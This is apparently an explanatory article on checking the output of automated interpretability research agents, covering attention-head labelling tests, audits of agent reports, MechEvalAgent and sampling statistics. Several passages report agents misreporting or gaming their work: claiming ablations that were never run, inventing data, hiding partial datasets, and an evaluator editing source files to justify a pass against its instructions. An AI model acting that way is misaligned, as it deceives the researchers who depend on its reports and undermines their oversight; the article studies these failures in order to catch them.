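$$\text{reported result} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}$$

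Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90, and the shuffle moves this value to "table", leaving almost nothing on "Mary". The agent would then see roughly this:

| α | "Mary" | "table" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The scores of both the agent and the single-pass system hardly changed up to an α of about 0.7, then fell substantially. The same pattern appeared with three random seeds. The fall rules out pure recitation, because an agent that only recalled head 9.9 from memory would have scored as well with random results as with real ones.

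The flat part of the curve is ambiguous because the agent may have relied on memory or detected the real pattern despite the noise. In the example, "Mary" still has a probability of 0.27 when α is 0.7. If the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the false word changes each time, while a name from the sentence always stays near the top.

The test also can't rule out that the agent combines recall with evidence. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on actual results, so it may follow misleading results even when it remembers the right answer. With clean results, that memory could help it choose among several plausible interpretations, and its score would overstate how well it would do on an unknown circuit. A sharper test would give the agent real results from a name mover but label them with the layer and head numbers of an S-inhibition head, changing nothing else. An agent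 that relies on its memory of those numbers would describe an S-inhibition head instead of a name mover.

Haklay and colleagues ran the noise test only on the indirect-object task, so there is no comparable evidence for the other circuits, where informed guessing may matter more than recall.

### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate an agent's groups without any published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. They first exchange the two heads' query and key weights and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They then do the same for the value and output weights. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average of the two changes:

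$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the swap, $M$ is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

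For example, suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and "John" 0.10. If swapping the query and key weights changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, the square root of the divergence is 0.25. If swapping the value and output weights changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, the square root is 0.02. The distance is about 0.14, and nearly all of it comes from where the heads attend.

To score a grouping, the researchers use the silhouette score. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

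$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 0.20, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. Haklay and colleagues averaged these scores over all heads in a circuit, using 40 examples per task. They left out the task with years, where all heads belong to one group.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean and best | Single pass, mean and best |
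|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03, 0.12 | −0.08, 0.21 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07, 0.15 | 0.00, 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02, 0.30 | 0.00, 0.30 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13, −0.09 | −0.09, −0.08 |

The published groups scored better than random ones on every task, which suggests that the distance captures something real. Both systems' groupings also beat random ones but usually scored below the experts', and again neither system was clearly better. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones. On the fifth, the Pythia task, there was almost no relation (a rank correlation of 0.03).

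A system could beat the random groups just by sorting heads by layer. Heads with the same function often sit in nearby layers. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 and 3, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Exchanging weights between distant layers may change the model's output simply because each head then reads a residual stream that it wasn't trained on. The random groups matched the others only in size, and a fairer control would also match their layers. The two systems had a further advantage because they grouped heads separately for each token position.

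Two heads that do different things can also look interchangeable when swapped, either because neither affects the output or because backup heads compensate for the swap. A pipeline should report the two parts separately, because their average doesn't show whether two heads differ in where they attend or in what they write (as with name movers and negative name movers).

Most importantly, the test scores how heads are grouped, not how the groups are labelled. An agent that correctly put the three name movers together but called them "verb detectors" would get the same score as one that labelled them correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose between several runs of the same system. That seems reasonable, provided the pipeline tests the chosen labels separately.

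### Results with newer models

The models behind these results are no longer the newest. Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, and the strongest models that Khan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task that involves sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text, and must find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

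The researchers then measured how well the chosen feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. They also added the feature's direction to the model's internal vectors and measured how much this steered its output towards the concept. These are the average scores over 20 concepts, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Separating texts | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by experts | 98.9 | 57.8 |
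| Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0 | 30.2 |

The agents score close to the experts at separating texts, but the difference in error rates is larger than the scores suggest. A score of 92.9 means ranking about 3.5 per cent of pairs of texts in the wrong order, while the experts' score means about 0.5 per cent. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements.

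On steering, the best agent scored little more than half as much as the experts. HyVE had similar trouble with causal tests. But comparing the agents with the experts isn't quite fair. The agents' search interface returned only activations, so they couldn't try steering with a feature before choosing it, whereas some of the experts' features came from a public list of features for steering. The low scores show that a feature chosen for its activations may steer poorly. The evaluation didn't test how well these newer models would design an intervention if they had the tools for one.

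## Reviewing an automated report

A researcher who uses an agent or any other automated pipeline ends up with a table of head labels, a candidate circuit and a written conclusion. Checking everything from scratch could take as long as doing the study by hand. It makes sense to start with checks that are cheap and can settle a claim on their own:

1. Match every claim to the code and saved output behind it. If the text describes an ablation that the code doesn't contain, that claim fails at once.
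2. Rerun the code in a fresh session and compare the numbers.
3. Look at raw examples, chosen at random.
4. Commission new experiments for the claims that are still standing.

### Reading the code and rerunning it

Reading and rerunning catch different faults. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, compared agents' research reports with the accompanying code. They started with 188 projects from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published machine-learning models, and dropped 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Their results for the other 96 projects work out as follows:

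| | Reported numbers reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code consistent with the report | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| At least one inconsistency | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

In 43 projects the numbers didn't reproduce, which a reviewer who only read the code would have missed. Another eight had reports that misdescribe what the code does, and rerunning the code alone wouldn't have revealed this. The most common inconsistencies were methods that differed substantially from their description (ten cases) and leaks of test data into training or tuning (seven). In a report on attention heads, the equivalent leak is testing the heads on the prompts used to select them.

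A failed rerun isn't always evidence against a claim. In one project, the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. Only the last stage would run, and it gave an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. Shen and colleagues recorded the project as "blocked" rather than "mismatched", and this distinction is useful in any review.

They also built an automated auditor, ReAgent. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it found 23 of the 28 inconsistent projects but also raised 16 false alarms. It judged 78 per cent of projects correctly on this question, compared with 71 per cent for an auditor that approved everything. Its warnings are useful for deciding where to look, but a person still has to check them.

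A reviewer can spot some suspicious results without reading the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave research agents a classification task in which 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so a properly run experiment should score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. One agent, The AI Scientist v2, reported between 97 and 100 per cent in four of 20 runs. Its code showed that it had often used only part of the dataset or invented a new one, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. An ablation effect of exactly zero, as in the Geneformer study, is just as suspicious.

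### MechEvalAgent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a set of agents called MechEvalAgent to review interpretability research. It runs on Claude Code and receives the plan, the code and data, a guide to the code, and the report. It then works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions:

| Area | What MechEvalAgent checks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the conclusions match the saved results? Does the code carry out every step of the plan? Are the effects large enough to matter, the choices justified and the uncertainty reported? Do tests confirm the proposed function of every component in the circuit? |
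| Reproducibility | Does the code run and compute what it should? Does a new session get results within 5 per cent of the original? |
| Generalizability | Does the finding hold for at least one example on another model, and one on new data? Does a new method work on a similar task? |

The new session gets the plan and code but not the report, because an agent that had read the report could just repeat its conclusions. The generalizability test is lenient, since one successful example is enough to pass.

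Bai and colleagues used MechEvalAgent to review 30 studies. In ten, a research agent replicated published work, such as the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, the agent investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers did the last ten. MechEvalAgent reviewed every study three times, and a study failed an item if it failed that item in any review.

| Problem | Share of studies (per cent) |
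|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility failure | over 90 |
| At least one coherence failure | 80 |
| No adequate measure of uncertainty | 80 |
| Code departs from the plan | 23.3 |
| Choices or conclusions lack justification | 23.3 |
| Effect too small | 6.7 |

All 20 of the agent's studies failed the checklist item on uncertainty, compared with four of the ten human studies. But over the whole checklist, the agent's studies passed about 75 per cent of items, compared with 79 per cent for the human studies.

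The two highest figures are partly due to the strict scoring rule, because every extra item and review is another chance for a flawless study to be failed by mistake. The three reviews usually agreed, which limits this effect. Some of the code failures may also be errors that the research agent fixed a few lines later.

In the replication of the indirect-object study, the agent wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the saved output showed that the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's logit difference. On its own, the circuit therefore gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one. In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation. A reviewer could catch both errors in minutes by comparing the conclusion with the saved output.

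A third case required a rerun. In a study of acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. Using fewer examples had made the result look worse, so a reviewer who checks only results that look good would miss cases like this.

### Ablations that never happened

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier post about the project, describes a research agent that claimed to have run ablation studies when its code showed otherwise. The agent also claimed causal validation based on checks that involved no intervention. In an indirect-object study described in the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), the agent's "validation" code only checked whether a component was on the list of components it had received. The code never ran the model,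 so every head on the list would have passed.

Both accounts show that such claims occur, but neither reports how often. For each causal claim, the reviewer should find the line of code that changes an activation, the model run that uses the changed activation, and the saved number that resulted, rather than just search the code for "ablation", because a function with that name may do something else. Hook tests can then show whether the code changed the right activation.

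### Who checks the checker?

Three MechEvalAgent researchers reviewed the same studies with the same checklist, one person per study. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on 86.4 per cent of items for the replications and 80.5 per cent for each of the other two groups. Overall agreement rose to 89.4 per cent when an item counted as failed only if at least two of the three automated reviews failed it.

These figures need to be compared with chance agreement, which is high because most items pass. If two reviewers each passed three quarters of the items at random, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Against that baseline, 80.5 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.48, and 89.4 per cent to 0.72. The actual kappas depend on how many items the human reviewers passed.

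The human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and missed 20, but it also found 51 that the reviewers had missed. One problem that only the reviewers noticed was that a neuron's reported effect of +0.13 came from a translation task alone, rather than from the average over all the tasks. The 51 problems that only MechEvalAgent found may not all be important. Much of the disagreement was about whether repeated blocks of code counted as redundant.

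People took 2.2 hours on average to review a study. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for the research agent's studies and about an hour for studies by people. Much of its value comes from running the code, so asking a language model to review only the written report is a poor substitute. Versions that saw only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with human reviewers only about 45 per cent of the time and marked too many items as failing.

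Tan admits that the team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. The paper reports that in early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy and rerun exactly, and it tended to interpret ambiguous items as passes. The team then restricted the evaluator's access to files and tracked changes with version control. The replication test also uses the same model as the original research, so the two may share mistakes.

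A researcher could test an evaluator by planting faults in a sound report and counting how many the evaluator catches. For example, they could delete an ablation from the code, move a hook to the wrong place or swap two head labels. The same test works for human reviewers.

### What practitioners report

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), by Bissell, Byun and Balsam, describes what the interpretability company has learned from using research agents in its daily work. It contains no failure rates, so it is best read as practitioners' experience.

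Their main complaint is that agents are too optimistic. An agent that can't download a dataset may invent data and plot the trend it expected to find. It may describe an F1 score of 0.5 (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) as "meaningful signal", or build its write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. It may also mistake a bug for a breakthrough, for example by accepting 100 per cent accuracy without checking it. These habits would produce false positives in a table of head labels.

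Goodfire recommends having agents work in notebooks, which keep code, output and commentary in one file. This makes it much easier to match claims to results. A notebook can still be misleading if its blocks ran out of order or someone edited a block after it ran, so the reviewer should restart the notebook and run every block in order.

Goodfire also uses other agents as critics, either after an experiment or while it is running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4, which is a good reason to choose a critic from a different model family. Even so, the company finds that human review is the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

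### Tracing results in Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds a review stage into the research system itself. Separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide on revisions. The agents communicate through saved files instead of a shared conversation, so the verification agent has a record to check.

The verification agent first checks whether the data, metrics and reported results are reliable and can be traced to completed experiments. If the evidence supports a conclusion, the agent tests it with other methods, datasets or models. If it fails, another agent sends the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision, with advice from a separate review by GPT-5.4.

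When Mechanist tried to test the claims of 16 published papers without seeing the papers, human experts scored its work between 83 and 92 per cent on four aspects of reliability, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code's scores. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the verification stage contributes.

Tracing a number to a completed experiment shows that it wasn't invented, but the label may still be wrong. Mechanist found what its team calls "belief heads" in Pythia-1B. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model should answer "Los Angeles" to a question about James's belief and "New Jersey" to a question about the facts. Zeroing head 4.1 cut accuracy on belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Zeroing three other heads cut accuracy on factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and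 raised accuracy on belief questions to 1.00. Ablating random heads changed little.

These are large effects with a sensible control, but a simpler label might explain most of them. The prompt contains the answer to the belief question but not to the factual one, so head 4.1 may just help the model copy from the prompt, and the other three may suppress copying. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help to decide between the two labels.

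A reviewer would also want to trace one of the accuracy figures. According to the paper, accuracy on the factual questions "remains at 0.71" without head 4.1, but the intact model's accuracy is 0.78 in the next comparison. Either the two figures come from different test sets or removing the head lowered accuracy by seven points, and the saved output should show which.

### Auditing labels by sampling

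Nobody can examine every label in a large table, so the reviewer needs a sample. A good method is to divide the heads into bands by score and draw at random within each band, including heads that the pipeline rejected. The strongest examples are a poor sample because their labels are the most likely to be right.

In this made-up example, a pipeline labels 200 heads that score at least 0.5, and reviewers examine 20 heads from each band:

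| Score | Heads | Examined | Wrong decisions | Estimated wrong decisions in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 7 | 35 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 (rejected) | 200 | 20 | 3 | 30 |

About 41 of the 200 labels (20.5 per cent) are wrong. Someone who examined only the top band would have estimated zero. Counting errors among the 60 labels examined would give 15 per cent, which is too low because the worst band is also the largest. The last row shows that the pipeline also missed about 30 heads that should have received the label.

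The reviewers shouldn't see the machine's label or score, unlike the students who checked GPT-4o's descriptions for MAPS. They should look at the head's attention and output on randomly chosen text and write their own description, or "no clear pattern" if they don't find one. Mixing in rejected heads also helps, because reviewers then can't assume that every head has a function. Someone else can compare the descriptions with the machine's labels afterwards.

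At least two people should judge each head independently, and the report should give their kappa as well as their raw agreement. If the reviewers often disagree, the label may be too vague to be right or wrong. For example, "previous-token head" leaves room for argument that a label like "gives its highest attention to the previous token in more than half of cases" would remove.

A small sample without errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share $p$ of all labels is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen labels are all correct is

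$$(1-p)^n$$

With an error rate of 10 per cent and a sample of 30, this is $0.9^{30}$, or 0.042, so a clean sample would still turn up about once in 24 audits. The highest error rate that gives at least a 5 per cent chance of a clean sample is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 0.095$$

If reviewers check 30 labels and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 10 per cent. In a table of 1,000 labels, about 90 could be wrong. The upper limit is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels checked, so bringing it down to 1 per cent takes about 300 labels without an error. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every wrong label they see.

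### Are human reviewers a good standard?

That assumption is doubtful. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a LessWrong post about a project from autumn 2025, studied automated explanations of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. They judged 50 explanations produced with Delphi, a widely used labelling library, and found that 19 of them, or 38 per cent, failed at least one of their criteria:

- seven were too broad or too narrow
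- seven described the text that activates the feature, when the feature was really about what the model would output next
- three were unclear or far too long
- two were factually wrong.

The 38 per cent is therefore a rate of unsatisfactory explanations, but only two of the 50 were plainly false. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 26 to 52 per cent, even if we treat the first 50 features as a random sample.

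They then compared explanations by human experts, Delphi and an agent of their own on 27 features. To score an explanation, a language model reads it and predicts which sentences activate the feature (detection) or whether the highlighted words do (fuzzing):

| Explanations by | Detection (per cent) | Fuzzing (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 |

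The experts could test their own prompts and steer the model with each feature, yet they had the best overall score on only one of the 27. Parkhamchuk and Payne mostly blame the scoring. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert's explanation also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. The longer description may cover more of the feature's weaker activations, but the scoring model applied it less accurately. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the one that scored highest, which also suggests that style can raise the score.

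Some of the human explanations may also have been worse, though the scores alone can't show whether they were. The experts wrote their explanations to satisfy the researchers' own criteria, so it isn't surprising that the researchers preferred them.

The study examined features, so its 38 per cent figure does not measure the error rate for attention heads. But it is easy to make a similar mistake with heads by describing where a head attends and missing what it writes. Human labels for heads can be wrong too. For example, the previous-token label of head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is doubtful. Human review is still useful for finding vague wording, missing controls and simpler explanations, but when a person and a pipeline disagree, the best way to settle it is to run a new test for which the two labels predict different results.

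### An invented audit

This example is an illustration, and the head and all the numbers are invented. A pipeline's report contains this entry:

> Head 17.5 is a date-retrieval head. It finds the year in a passage and copies it into the answer. Ablation on 200 held-out questions confirms that the model needs it to answer questions about dates.

The reviewer starts with the code and orders new experiments only after the raw examples have raised a specific doubt:

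| Check | Finding | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Match the claim to code and saved output | The ablation exists, but it covers only 20 questions, all of which the pipeline had used to select the head | "200 held-out questions" goes |
| Rerun from a fresh session, with hook tests | The tests pass, and the log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.40 nats, as reported | The effect stands for those 20 questions |
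| Inspect 40 random passages that contain a year and another number, with the label hidden | Top attention goes to the year in 17, the other number in 18 and elsewhere in 5 | "Finds the year" becomes "often attends to a number" |
| Test the OV circuit on 100 numbers | The attended number is among the five most promoted tokens for 88 of them, against 9 for an average head | "Copies" stands |
| Ablate on 200 new date questions, with matched controls | The log-probability falls by 0.22 nats, against 0.03 for heads from the same layer, while accuracy falls from 91 to 88 per cent | The head helps, but "needs" goes |
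| Ablate on other tasks | The fall is 0.24 nats for questions about prices and 0.02 for questions about names | "Date" goes |

The reviewer replaces the entry with a narrower one:

> In short passages, head 17.5 often attends to a number and promotes it as the answer. Removing the head lowers the model's confidence in the right answer to questions about dates and prices, but the model still answers most date questions correctly.
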